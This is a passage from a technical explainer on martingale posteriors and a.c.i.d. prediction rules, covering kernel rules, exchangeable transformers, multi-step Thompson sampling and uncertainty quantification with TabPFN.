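The *parametric bootstrap* is the score-update rule from the bus example. Its estimate is a martingale, so the predictions don't drift to first order. The second-order drift is proportional to the squared step size, or about 1/n². After ten waits that averaged 4 minutes, the chance of a wait longer than 12 minutes is 4.98% for the next bus and 5.03% for the one after it. Battiston and Cappello prove that the rule is a.c.i.d. under conditions on how smoothly the family changes with its parameter. These cover the bus example only if the estimated mean is confined to a fixed range.

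Kernel estimates need more care. Their version starts with some initial guess, and each new observation receives a kernel of width hₙ and weight 1/n. Suppose the next simulated observation comes from the kernel around an earlier observation Xᵢ. The rule then puts a new kernel around the simulated value, and the result, averaged over the possible values, is a kernel around Xᵢ with variance hᵢ² + hₙ₊₁² instead of hᵢ². For bell-shaped kernels this leads to

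ξ(n) = [C/(n(n + 1))] × (hₙ₊₁²/h₁² + … + hₙ₊₁²/hₙ²),

where C is a constant. Only a kernel of zero width makes every term vanish, and the rule is then the Bayesian bootstrap. Mike West had proved a similar result in 1991 for ordinary kernel estimates, and he asked whether any statistical model lies behind them. The a.c.i.d. answer is that one does in the limit, provided the widths shrink fast enough.

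If the widths stay constant, every ratio is 1, so ξ(n) is C/(n + 1) and the sum is infinite. The variance of the predictions also grows without limit. Each step adds h²/(n + 1) on average, which comes to 4.6h² between the tenth observation and the thousandth. Widths of e⁻ⁿ keep both the sum and the variance finite, with ξ(n) at about 0.23/n². But the width is only 0.000045 at n = 10, so the rule soon becomes the Bayesian bootstrap with very little noise added.

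Widths that shrink like a power of n, as they usually do in density estimation, fail the test because the most recent kernels are about as narrow as the new one. Battiston and Cappello point out that their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. For widths of n^(−1/5), the total added variance is finite, which suggests that the failure comes from the bound rather than the rule.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many randomised decision trees, resembles a kernel estimate. Leo Breiman showed in 2000 that a simplified forest with very many trees gives each data point a weight that falls off exponentially with distance. Battiston and Cappello therefore study a rule with double-exponential kernels, whose widths must again shrink quickly. Their proof wrongly treats the sum of two double-exponential variables as double-exponential, but a direct calculation gives an even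 smaller bound. The result applies to this idealised online forest and may not hold for standard forest software. A trained network such as TabPFN, which predicts from tables of data, has no formula of this kind to inspect.

To test the kernel rules, Battiston and Cappello drew 100 random mixtures of simple distributions, simulated a dataset from each, and built 95% intervals for the distribution at 100 points. The table gives the median share of points where the interval contained the true value.

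| | 50 observations | 200 observations | Seconds (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.994 | 0.931 | 73.6 |
| Kernel rule, bell-shaped | 0.831 | 0.769 | 11.6 |
| Kernel rule, double-exponential | 0.744 | 0.719 | 9.4 |
| Mixture of plug-in bell curves | 0.572 | 0.509 | 0.4 |
| Copula rule | 0.500 | 0.541 | not reported |

Only the conventional Bayesian model came near 95%. It had the advantage of being designed for data of this kind, but so did the copula rule, which did about as badly as the mixture of plug-in curves even though it satisfies the martingale condition exactly. The kernel rules were too confident, and became more so with more data.

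They did better at regression. With 200 observations, the double-exponential kernel's intervals contained about 90% of the true curve, compared with 94% for a Gaussian process that matched how the data were generated and 34% for the Dirichlet process mixture.

### The prediction is no longer the average limit

Under an exact martingale, the current prediction is the expected value of the final one. An a.c.i.d. rule can lose this, but only by a limited amount. Write p_∞ for the final probability of A. The expected difference between p_∞ and pₙ is the sum of all the expected changes from now on:

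E[p_∞ | data] − pₙ = E[pₙ₊₁ − pₙ | data] + E[pₙ₊₂ − pₙ₊₁ | data] + …

The definition limits the first term to ξ(n), the second to ξ(n + 1), and so on, whatever their signs. If the bounds don't depend on the data,

|E[p_∞ | data] − pₙ| ≤ ξ(n) + ξ(n + 1) + ξ(n + 2) + …

*Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) proves this for all events at once. When the bounds depend on the data, the same argument works with their expected values. The inequality can't be improved in general, because under the jump rule the expected total is 0.4 and the prediction rises by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.9.

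For the plug-in bell curve, the sum is about 0.35/n, or 0.0035 at 100 observations. The proven bound is much weaker. Battiston and Cappello show that ξ(n) is at most C/(n + 1)², and their proof gives C = 68,620 for a single measured quantity. The resulting limit on the bias is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until there are nearly 70,000 observations. The theorem establishes that the bias vanishes, but finding its size requires calculation or simulation.

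This bias is toward heavier tails. After ten measurements with variance 1, the plug-in rule predicts with a bell curve, whose average fourth power is 3. Averaging all the final curves the rule might reach gives a curve whose average fourth power is about 3.56. The averaged curve has heavier tails because it accounts for uncertainty about the mean and the variance, which the plug-in curve ignores. It is arguably the better forecast for the eleventh measurement. Battiston and Cappello prove that predictions for observations further ahead get closer to the averaged curve, so a forecaster can approximate it by pooling many long simulations. They also argue that some bias need not matter, since statisticians routinely accept biased estimators.

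The bias breaks the variance split. The jump rule gives its first flip a variance of 0.25. Its limit has no spread, so the epistemic part is zero, and the aleatoric part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other 0.16 comes from the rule's foreseeable drift and is neither epistemic nor aleatoric.

### Limit theorems and credible intervals

The November 2026 paper on limit theorems first shows that convergence requires slightly less than was thought. The total of ξ(n) must be finite with probability one, but its expected value may be infinite. Under this condition, the running average of any quantity that stays between fixed bounds also converges. For example, the share of measurements above 10 converges, but the mean of the measurements may not.

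Predictions can converge even when the running average of the observations does not. In one counterexample, the observations are independent. The nth is zero with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which values above x have probability 1/log x. Here ξ(n) is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and the predictions converge to certainty that the next observation is zero. But rare, enormous values keep occurring, and they make the running average grow without limit. For c.i.d. data, this cannot happen if the first observation has a finite expected absolute value.

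The paper also gives *credible intervals*, which contain the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. For the final probability of an event, an approximate 95% interval is

pₙ ± 1.96 √(Vₙ/n), where Vₙ = (1/n) × [1²(p₁ − p₀)² + 2²(p₂ − p₁)² + … + n²(pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²].

As in the normal approximation for c.i.d. rules, the squared future revisions determine the interval's width, and Vₙ estimates them from past revisions. Computing the interval requires no simulation, but the result depends on the order in which the data arrived, even for some rules whose predictions are unaffected by that order.

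The most important condition is that √n times the sum ξ(n) + ξ(n + 1) + … must tend to zero, so that the bias is negligible compared with the width of the interval. Values of ξ(n) proportional to 1/n² meet this condition, but values proportional to 1/n^(3/2) do not, although both have a finite sum. For the kernel rule with widths of e⁻ⁿ, Vₙ approaches p(1 − p), so a prediction of 0.7 after a thousand observations gives an interval from 0.672 to 0.728. This matches the textbook margin of error for a proportion, as expected, because the rule is so close to the bootstrap.

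### How weak asymptotic exchangeability is

Battiston and Cappello describe asymptotic exchangeability as sufficient for this kind of inference. Dreassi and colleagues object that statisticians greatly overestimate it. Asymptotic exchangeability concerns only late stretches of fixed length, but people treat the entire sequence after some late point as independent draws from one unknown distribution, which is a much stronger claim.

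The sequence with a slowly moving centre shows the difference. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair has the same covariance. Here the covariance of the 1,000th observation with the next one is 0.9995, with the 4,000th it is 0.5, and with the 100,000th it is 0.1. Starting later doesn't make the covariances equal, because some pairs will always be far enough apart for their covariance to be small. This sequence isn't a counterexample to the a.c.i.d. theorem, since its predictions never converge. The distance between the distributions of the next two observations shrinks only like 1/n, which has an infinite sum.

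Another of their examples compares two rules whose predictions get closer and closer. For a coin, one rule could be the observed share of heads, s/n, and the other the urn rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2). After a thousand flips, their predictions differ by less than 0.001, whatever the flips were. But if each rule's predictions are used to simulate the flips, the observed share repeats the first result forever, while the urn rule can settle on any share of heads. Rules whose predictions converge are therefore not always interchangeable, although a simulation that starts from real data with both heads and tails doesn't get stuck on one result this way.

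The objection applies to anyone who cites asymptotic exchangeability alone to justify trusting a posterior, or who replaces a rule with a convenient approximation because the two agree in the long run. It also applies to intervals for a long-run average that take their margin of error from the exchangeable limit, since that margin can be wrong even for c.i.d. data. The intervals for a.c.i.d. rules are better justified, because the proof concerns the sequence itself and puts explicit conditions on its revisions. A simulated posterior for the probability of an event also withstands the objection if the predictions converge with probability one. A finite total of ξ(n) guarantees this convergence, but asymptotic exchangeability does not.

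Dreassi and colleagues suggest two stronger requirements. The first is that the predictions converge to their limit in total variation, so that the error vanishes for all events at once. The plug-in bell curve meets this requirement. Battiston and Cappello show that an a.c.i.d. rule with fixed, summable bounds also meets it whenever the limiting distribution has a density, but it is still unknown whether the kernel rule's limit has one. The second requirement is that the distribution of the whole remaining sequence converge in total variation to an exchangeable one. The two sequences would then have to agree on every event about the distant future, including the behaviour of long-run averages, which would answer most of the objection. Dreassi and colleagues expect few rules in real use to satisfy this second requirement.

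## Training sequence models on exchangeable data

All the rules described so far are formulas that somebody wrote down. A neural network can instead learn a rule from examples, provided there are many related sequences. Suppose a mint has made thousands of coins with different biases, and we have a record of fifty flips of each. The network receives the first few flips of a coin and predicts the next one. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty, or *loss*, over all the flips. The weights then stay fixed, and the network predicts a new coin's next flip from the earlier flips in its input. This is an example of *in-context learning*.

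After a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, the prediction with the lowest loss is the fraction of all such coins that land heads on the eleventh flip. If the mint's biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that fraction is two thirds, as under the urn rule. If half the coins have a bias of 0.4 and half a bias of 0.6, it is 0.57. The network never receives a bias or a prior, so any difference between its predictions for the two mints must come from the recorded flips.

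### Fitting a prior by predicting

By the chain rule, the penalties for one coin add up to minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the coin's whole record. Minimising the loss therefore makes the recorded sequences as probable as possible under the network. Statisticians do the same thing in *empirical Bayes*, where they choose the prior that makes a collection of datasets most probable.

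The family of urn rules with weight c on a fair-coin guess is a simple case. A particular sequence with seven heads in ten has probability 1/1320 if c = 2 and 1/955 if c = 20. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/11 if c = 2 and 1/217 if c = 20. A mint of nearly fair coins produces few runs of ten heads, so the larger c fits its records better, while the smaller c is a better fit for a mint with many lopsided coins. Ye and Namkoong point out that training a sequence model is the same procedure as fitting c to the records, with the network's weights in place of c. The network can also represent priors outside such simple families.

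With too few training sequences, the best-fitting prior may be little more than a list of the training cases. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained networks on sums of the form z = ax + by, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each sequence had its own hidden a and b, which the network had to infer from examples. They varied the number of (a, b) pairs in training from 32 to 512, and the networks became accurate on unseen pairs only with at least 256 training pairs.

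Epistemic uncertainty fell sharply at the same point. But Qchohi and Rossi measured it with an approximate distribution over the network's weights, not by simulating further examples, so their measure mostly reflects what the network learned in training. When they gave a trained network more examples of one sum, the measure first rose and then fell, whereas a Bayesian's uncertainty about a and b would fall, on average, with every example.

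A somewhat wrong prior adds little to a model's loss. Ye and Namkoong prove that if an exchangeable model's parameter θ consists of d numbers, and its prior gives some weight to values near the best one, then the model's extra loss over T items grows only like (d/2) log T. For the urn rule on a fair coin, the extra loss is about 1.6 over 100 flips and 2.7 over 1,000, compared with unavoidable losses of 69 and 693. The result does not apply if the prior gives no weight to values near the best one.

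### From loss to posterior

Ye and Namkoong also use the loss to bound the error in long-run quantities, such as the share of patients who recover. If the true sequence and the model's are both c.i.d., as they assume, the error is at most a constant times the square root of the long-run extra loss per item. They apply this bound to simulated futures, but it can't hold for each run separately, because even a perfect model that has seen only ten flips produces runs that end at different values. The bound makes sense only if both limits come from the same infinite sequence.

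A finite version needs no such assumption. Suppose the simulation will contain n items, and let D be the model's total expected extra loss over the next n items, compared with the true predictive probabilities. For any event about the completed dataset, such as "more than 65% heads", the model's probability then differs from the correct one by at most √(D/2) on average. This follows from the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by extra loss.

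Because D is a sum, small errors add up over long simulations. An extra loss of 0.0002 per flip limits the average error to 0.1 over 100 simulated flips, but only to 0.32 over 1,000. With q = 0.99, the recency-weighted rule has a long-run extra loss on a fair coin of about 0.0025 per flip, less than half a per cent of the total loss. A network that had learned this rule would look nearly perfect on a plot of its loss, yet its martingale posterior would put all its weight on biases of 0 and 1.

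Ordinary training also evaluates predictions only up to the length of the training sequences, while predictive resampling often has to continue far past that length. This is the main practical reason for trying to build exchangeability into the network.

### Whole examples, not tokens

A language model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens are not exchangeable. "The patient slept badly" is far more probable than the same words in a random order. Ye and Namkoong apply exchangeability to whole documents, such as a question together with its answer. Reordering the question-and-answer pairs should leave their joint probability unchanged, but the tokens inside each pair stay in order.

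The martingale condition applies to the probability of a complete answer. Comparing a model's prediction for the next token with its prediction for the token after that would reveal meaningless violations in every competent language model.

When items have inputs, such as questions, the martingale condition applies to the predicted answer to each fixed question. It assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one distribution, so a simulation needs a source of future questions as well as answers. A clinician who chooses each question based on the last answer breaks this assumption, because the order of the questions then carries information.

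### Shuffling, penalties and masks

Ye and Namkoong tried three ways to encourage exchangeability in *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a list of numbers, which it updates in layers using information from other items. An *attention mask* determines which items can contribute to each update. Most language models use a *causal* mask, which allows only earlier items to contribute. They also use *positional embeddings*, which encode each item's place in the sequence.

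The simplest method is to shuffle the training sequences. Ye and Namkoong used 32 orderings. Fully shuffled data are exchangeable, so a network that fitted them perfectly would be exchangeable too, at least up to the training length. Their original data were already exchangeable, so shuffling could only add more examples of the same kind.

Another method adds a penalty for violating the c.i.d. condition. At each point in a training sequence, the computer simulates 50 possible next items and averages the network's predictions for the item after that. The penalty measures the difference between this average and the current prediction. To simplify the calculation, Ye and Namkoong treat both as bell curves, so the penalty compares only their means and variances. It would not penalise the plug-in bell curve from the previous section at all, because that model's predictions for the next two observations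 differ only in shape.

The last method changes the network. The resulting *exchangeable transformer* has no positional embeddings, combines each input with its label in a single token, and bases each prediction on the completed input-label pairs before it.

In the test, every sequence followed a linear relationship with its own hidden coefficients, so the exact posterior was available for comparison. The exchangeable transformer had 0.22 million weights. Its simulated posteriors were orders of magnitude closer to the exact ones than those of a 9-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2, whether or not GPT-2 was trained with the shuffling or the penalty. The exchangeable transformer also predicted well on sequences longer than those in training, even when the training sequences had only eight items. GPT-2 predicted poorly on these longer sequences, though removing its positional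 embeddings helped.

The exchangeable transformer still needed reasonably long training sequences. The table gives the divergence between its posterior and the exact one, where zero means a perfect match.

| Items per training sequence | 1 coefficient | 2 coefficients | 4 coefficients | 8 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.65 | 7.96 | 7.19 | 12.61 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 1.09 | 3.64 | 6.19 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.499 |
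| 128 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.187 |

For two bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 0.023 means their centres are about a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and a divergence of 10.65 means they are more than four and a half standard deviations apart. The first row is unsurprising because a network trained on sequences of two items has never had more than one earlier item to learn from.

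### Ignoring order is not enough

Mittal and colleagues showed that a network which ignores the order of its context is not necessarily exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong, like the designers of earlier networks of this kind, had assumed that it was. A mask can make the prediction from a given set of items independent of their order, but the c.i.d. property relates that prediction to the ones the network would make from a larger set, and no mask controls this relation.

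The jump rule has the same defect. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first two flips are independent, each with a 2/3 chance of heads. The third flip lands tails with probability equal to the share of heads so far. The order of past flips never affects the prediction for the next one. But given only that the first flip lands heads, the chance of tails is 1/3 on the second flip and 5/6 on the third.

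The mistake affects one of Ye and Namkoong's theoretical examples, a single-layer transformer. If every input is 1, it predicts w times the sum of the observations, divided by n + 1, where w is a trained weight. They state that any fixed w gives an exchangeable model. This is true for w = 1, where the prediction is the Bayesian posterior mean for a normal distribution with unknown mean. It is false for w = 0.5, where ten observations that average 2 give a prediction of 0.91, but the expected next prediction is 0.87. In a long simulation the expected prediction approaches zero, whatever the real data were.

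Training can still bring a network close to the c.i.d. property, because the true predictions have it and matching them lowers the loss. Whether ignoring order helps therefore has to be tested. Mittal and colleagues compared two small transformers on noisy samples from random smooth curves. One used a causal mask, and the other let all the context items attend to one another, which made its predictions independent of their order. The two did about equally well on sequences no longer than those in training. On longer sequences, the model with the causal mask did about 10% better, and it was up to 20% more efficient in training.

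Simulation also takes less computation with the causal mask. Under the order-blind mask, each new simulated item changes the values computed for every earlier item, so the computer has to recalculate them all. The work grows with the cube of the sequence length, compared with the square for a causal mask.

Ye and Namkoong used a different mask, which may be why these results seem to contradict theirs. As they describe it, each completed pair uses information only from itself and earlier pairs, which is close to the causal mask that did better in the second comparison. With more than one layer, such a mask makes the output depend on order. In the first layer, the second item receives information from the first but not the other way round, and later layers pass the difference on. Their network had twelve layers, so its success probably came more from dropping positional embeddings and keeping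 each input with its label than from any indifference to order. Both studies used only synthetic data, so neither shows which design is best for real records.

### One step or many

Even a perfect sequence model can lead to bad decisions if its user looks only one item ahead. Mittal and colleagues compare one-step inference, which treats all future items as independent draws from the current prediction, with multi-step inference (predictive resampling). One-step inference treats a coin known to be fair the same as a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

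The theorem gives the one-step forecast's shortfall as a difference in average log-probability. For a perfect model, the shortfall is the sum, over the future items, of the mutual information between each item and the future items before it. After ten bell-curve measurements with the same variances as before, it is 0.0035 for the next two measurements, 0.11 for the next ten and 3.2 for the next hundred. A shortfall of 3.2 means that the multi-step forecast typically gives the actual measurements a joint density about 24 times as high as the one-step forecast does.

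The difference is easy to see in a *bandit* problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. *Regret* is the reward lost by not always playing the best arm. *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. A player can implement it by drawing one plausible average reward for each arm and playing the arm with the highest draw.

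Suppose a player knows that one arm always pays 0 and another pays −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One-step Thompson sampling draws a single reward from each arm and chooses the arm with the higher draw. The draw from the worse arm is positive 31% of the time, so the player keeps choosing it in 31% of rounds and loses about 0.15 per round on average. Multi-step Thompson sampling instead averages a long simulated run from each arm. The worse arm's average is always close to −0.5, so the player avoids it. Mittal and colleagues use a case like this to prove that one-step Thompson sampling can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

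In their experiment with two arms and 100 rounds, simulating 100 rewards per arm before each choice reduced regret by up to 60%. They also tested *active learning*, in which the computer chooses which inputs to have labeled next. Multi-step inference reached the same accuracy as one-step inference with about a tenth of the labels. This probably overstates the usual advantage, because they designed the task so that some groups of inputs had much noisier labels than others, and one-step inference wastes its requests on the noisy groups.

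### Generating the missing outcomes

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) builds a full decision method on multi-step simulation. Its main example is a news site with a new set of articles each day. In a table with a row for each article and a column for each visitor, each cell would hold that visitor's response if shown that article. The site can fill in only one cell per column.

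When a visitor arrives, the network simulates a response for each empty cell in the table, one at a time, conditional on the cells already filled. The site shows the article with the highest average response in the completed table, then records the visitor's real response and discards the simulated ones. If the network's probabilities are correct, each article's chance of being shown equals the posterior probability that it is the best, as Thompson sampling requires.

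This argument needs neither exchangeability nor the c.i.d. property. The best article in a finite table depends on finitely many responses, and the chain rule is enough to simulate those correctly. For example, if visitors lost interest as the day went on, a model that included this trend would still give the right probabilities.

With K articles, T visitors and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per visitor is at most √(K log K/(2T)). For ten articles, this bound is 0.11 with 1,000 visitors and 0.034 with 10,000. Headlines can reduce regret, because the site rarely shows articles that are very unlikely to be the best given their headlines. With 100 articles and 10,000 visitors, the bound is 0.15, but it falls to 0.057 if the headlines leave only ten plausible candidates.

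A trained network's probabilities are only approximate, and if it underrates an article, the site may never collect the responses that would correct the error. Cai and colleagues nevertheless prove that the extra regret, averaged over days like those in the training data, depends directly on the network's extra loss on past data, with no additional multiplier to account for the site choosing which data to collect. They assume exchangeability only for the real responses, not for the network, and this assumption makes predicting each response from the earlier ones the right training task. For a decision about a finite population, then, accuracy over whole sequences matters more than satisfying the martingale property exactly. Because the guarantee applies only on average, the site may still choose poorly on an unusual day.

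*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to visitors with known characteristics. After completing the table, the computer fits a *policy*, a rule for choosing an article from a visitor's characteristics, and applies it to the current visitor. The designer can build in constraints such as fairness or a limited budget. This version assumes that the pairs of characteristics and responses are exchangeable and that the distribution of characteristics is known. The paper measures regret against the policy the designer would have fitted to the real table, so low regret doesn't show that the designer chose a good kind of policy to fit.

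### Two answers to the same question

Long sequences about one coin or one article are hard to get. Often there are at most two observations, such as two doctors' readings of the same X-ray. The method that Johnson and colleagues use to detect "cheating" amounts to training a sequence model on sequences of length two, treating each question as a coin. The pair formula then gives the epistemic variance.

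The test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true distribution of labels was nearly known. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the possible labels. The harder version of the task had extra labels and scrambled the centre of each photograph.

| | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
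|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network that outputs a distribution over probabilities | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair training, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, network with a Gaussian process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were the same on both tasks, although its error nearly tripled. With pair training, the uncertainty estimates followed the error closely, and the predictions were similarly accurate. Some pair-trained networks overfit and produced negative variance estimates, which, like the two flips that always differ, are impossible if both answers come from one hidden distribution. Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage negative estimates.

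Pairs can also help detect false statements. Suppose a model is 25% sure that a certain digit of π is 7, and that people who know the digit would say "That is 7" with probability 0.4, since they might phrase it differently. The model gives this sentence a probability of 0.1. If it first receives "That is 7" as someone else's answer, the probability rises to 0.4. Dividing 0.1 by 0.4 removes the effect of phrasing and recovers the model's 25% confidence in the digit. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, the chance that the true source would never produce a given sentence is at most 1 minus this ratio. In a test on the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements mostly stayed within the limit. But some ratios exceeded 1, which shouldn't happen, and a few malformed answers produced ratios above 10,000.

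The variance alone gives loose intervals. To guarantee that 95% of the true probabilities lie within 0.1 of the prediction, the reported variance has to be 0.0005 or less, while the urn's variance after ten flips is 0.0171. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) therefore generalises from two answers to k answers. Ideally, the model predicts a whole distribution over probabilities. It is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all cases that receive the same predicted distribution, the true probabilities have that distribution. Its epistemic uncertainty then describes real cases as well as the spread of the model's own simulations.

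As with repeated flips of one coin, k independent answers give only the averages of the first k powers of the true probability, so very different situations can look alike. In one set of X-rays, half the scans might have a 0.4 chance of needing a cast and half a 0.6 chance. In another, 96% might have a chance of 0.5, 2% a chance of 0, and 2% a chance of 1. Both sets have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, and three opinions per scan can't distinguish them. Four opinions barely can, because the probability of four yeses is 0.0776 in the first set and 0.08 in the second.

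Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the error from using only k answers shrinks like 1/√k. But the number of questions their correction method needs grows like the number of possible labels raised to the power k. With ten labels, going from two answers to four multiplies the number of questions by 100.

Multiple answers to the same question are easy to collect from a crowd of annotators, or from a large model that a smaller one is learning to imitate. An outcome that happens once, such as whether a particular patient recovers, provides only one answer. Pairing two patients with similar records doesn't solve this, because the pair formula would count any hidden difference in their chances of recovery as aleatoric uncertainty.

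## Uncertainty from tabular foundation models

A *prior-data fitted network* (PFN) trains on simulated tables, which avoids the shortage of related sequences. For each table, a simulator draws a rule, uses it to generate rows of features and outcomes, and hides some of the outcomes. The network receives the complete rows, called the *context*, and the features of a row whose outcome is hidden. It outputs a distribution q for that outcome. The training penalty is the same logarithmic one as for the mint's coins. After training, a user can supply a real table as the context.

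Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, show why this training aims at a Bayesian prediction. For a context D and features x, the average penalty is

C + E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))].

Here p is the Bayesian predictive distribution whose prior is the simulator's distribution over rules, and C doesn't depend on the network. The KL divergence is zero only when p and q agree, so a perfectly trained PFN would output p. A real PFN only approximates p because its network, training data and optimisation are limited.

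TabPFN's simulator mixes causal models, in which some columns depend on others, with randomly drawn neural networks. For a numerical outcome, TabPFN divides the range into bins and gives each bin a probability. *TabPFN* (2025), an assessment written for statisticians, found that the model often outperformed the method it was compared with. Shi and colleagues tested versions 2.6 and 3, and the other studies discussed here used versions 2 and 2.5.

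TabPFN predicts the distribution of a single outcome. Suppose it predicts a patient's recovery time with a mean of ten days and a standard deviation of four. That spread could come almost entirely from variation between patients, or much of it could come from uncertainty about the average recovery time. The prediction doesn't separate the two, so it gives no interval for the average. It also gives no interval for a treatment effect, which is a difference between two averages, and the network doesn't output regression coefficients.

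Shi and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, they used TabPFN 2.6 to estimate how a particular mutation changes a protein's stability, with 20 different contexts of 100 mutations each. Six estimates were positive and 14 were negative. In the second, they estimated the effect of a job-training programme on earnings before the programme began. The true effect is zero, but for one profile of participant, the estimates ranged from −676 to 952 dollars.

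### How far TabPFN departs from the property

If TabPFN's predictions were exactly Bayesian, predictive resampling would recover the posterior. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) found that resampling came close to the exact posterior for a small transformer trained on simulated coin flips with a uniform prior. For example, after five heads in 32 flips, the shares of heads in its simulated futures closely followed that posterior. TabPFN's prior covers so many kinds of table that no exact posterior is available for comparison, so researchers have looked for violations of the martingale condition instead.

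There is little direct evidence on whether tabular foundation models satisfy the martingale property. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid simulating from TabPFN partly because other researchers had found violations in language models, which is only indirect evidence about a network trained on tables. *TabMGP* tested TabPFN itself. The test started with 100 rows of two features and a yes-or-no outcome, then simulated up to 1,000 more outcomes, all for the same feature values. At some steps, it measured the absolute gap between the current prediction and the expected next one, and it used these measurements to estimate the running total of the gaps over all steps. That total must level off if the prediction rule is a.c.i.d. with summable bounds. For ten choices of feature values, the estimates suggested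 that it does not.

*TabMGP* presents these totals only as curves and warns that the late gaps are smaller than the network's numerical precision. Because the totals add up absolute values, rounding errors can't cancel and would make the total grow even for an exactly Bayesian rule. The test context is also unusual because most of its rows have identical features by the end.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to check the quasi-martingale condition on TabPFN, which was inconclusive because random error in the simulations hid any drift. TabPFN probably isn't exactly c.i.d., but these tests do not reliably measure how far it is from being c.i.d.

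### Continuing with a copula update

Nagler and Rügamer use TabPFN once and then switch to a rule that is certain to be a martingale. For a chosen set of feature values x, their method works as follows:

1. Obtain TabPFN's predictive distribution at x.
2. Draw an outcome from the current distribution.
3. Update the distribution with a copula rule of the kind that Fong and colleagues use.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 simulated outcomes, then record their median or another quantity of interest.
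5. Return to TabPFN's original prediction and start a new run, for 50 runs in all.

Every simulated row has the same features, so the method doesn't need to model future features. It also calls TabPFN only once, for the starting prediction. If it called TabPFN throughout a long simulation, each call would take longer as the table grew.

The copula's weights determine the spread. With d features, the weight on observation i + 1 is (2/(i + 1))^β, where β = 1/2 + 2/(1.1d + 4). Nagler and Rügamer enlarge these weights to compensate for stopping after 50 draws. They chose β below 1 because flexible methods learn slowly when there are many features, and setting β to 1 led to severe undercoverage in their tests.

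Awkwardly, this choice makes the epistemic share of the predicted variance depend only on the numbers of rows and columns in the table, not on its contents. The rule's variance can be worked out in the same way as for the urn and the recency-weighted rule. With 200 real rows, the epistemic share is roughly 7% for one feature and 88% for ten. With ten features and 2,000 rows, it is still about 69%. Two tables with the same numbers of rows and columns get the same share, even if one has almost no noise and the other has a great deal.

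In simulations where the exact posterior was available, coverage was mostly near or above the 90% target but fell to about 80% in some settings with 50 rows. Nagler and Rügamer also tested eight public datasets, using a fifth of each as the context. For the 90th percentile of the outcome, the copula method's 90% intervals had coverage of 79% to 99%, compared with 57% to 90% for a bootstrap that reran TabPFN on resampled tables. The copula method took 5 to 21 seconds per dataset, and the bootstrap took 10 to 76 seconds.

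Because the true percentiles are unknown in real data, the reference was another PFN prediction that used the remaining four fifths. Two predictions from the same network can share an error, so the intervals may miss the true percentiles more often than these figures suggest.

The method also depends on the quality of TabPFN's first prediction. When Nagler and Rügamer artificially narrowed that prediction, coverage fell. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* that the quality varies a lot between problems. They compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes, so lower is better. On one standard test function with ten inputs and 100 observations, TabPFN scored 2.46 and the Gaussian process 0.11. On another, with 400 observations, TabPFN scored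 0.50 and the Gaussian process 1.59. These intervals are for outcomes, so the comparison tests the first prediction and not the uncertainty about a mean.

### Simulating with TabPFN throughout

*TabMGP* uses TabPFN for every simulated outcome, and its target is usually a set of regression coefficients:

1. Pick a row at random from the table so far, including simulated rows, and copy its features. This is the Bayesian bootstrap applied to the features.
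2. Give TabPFN the whole table and draw an outcome for those features from its prediction.
3. Add the new row to the table and repeat, normally 500 times.
4. Fit the regression to the completed table and record its coefficients.
5. Return to the real table and start a new run, for 100 runs in all.

As in Fong and colleagues' definition, the target is the best-fitting regression for the whole population.

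The study used 11 simulated and 19 real set-ups, with 100 tables per set-up and 20 to 200 rows in each table. For real data, the full dataset served as the population. The table below shows how many set-ups reached the 95% target, with details for two of them. "Size" is the total posterior variance of the coefficients.

| | Set-ups with at least 95% coverage | Simulated linear data: coverage | Size | Wine quality: coverage | Size |
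|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN throughout | 22 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 8 of 30 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 39.8 |
| Copula rule | 25 of 28 | 0.99 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Normal approximation | 27 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.91 | 26.3 |
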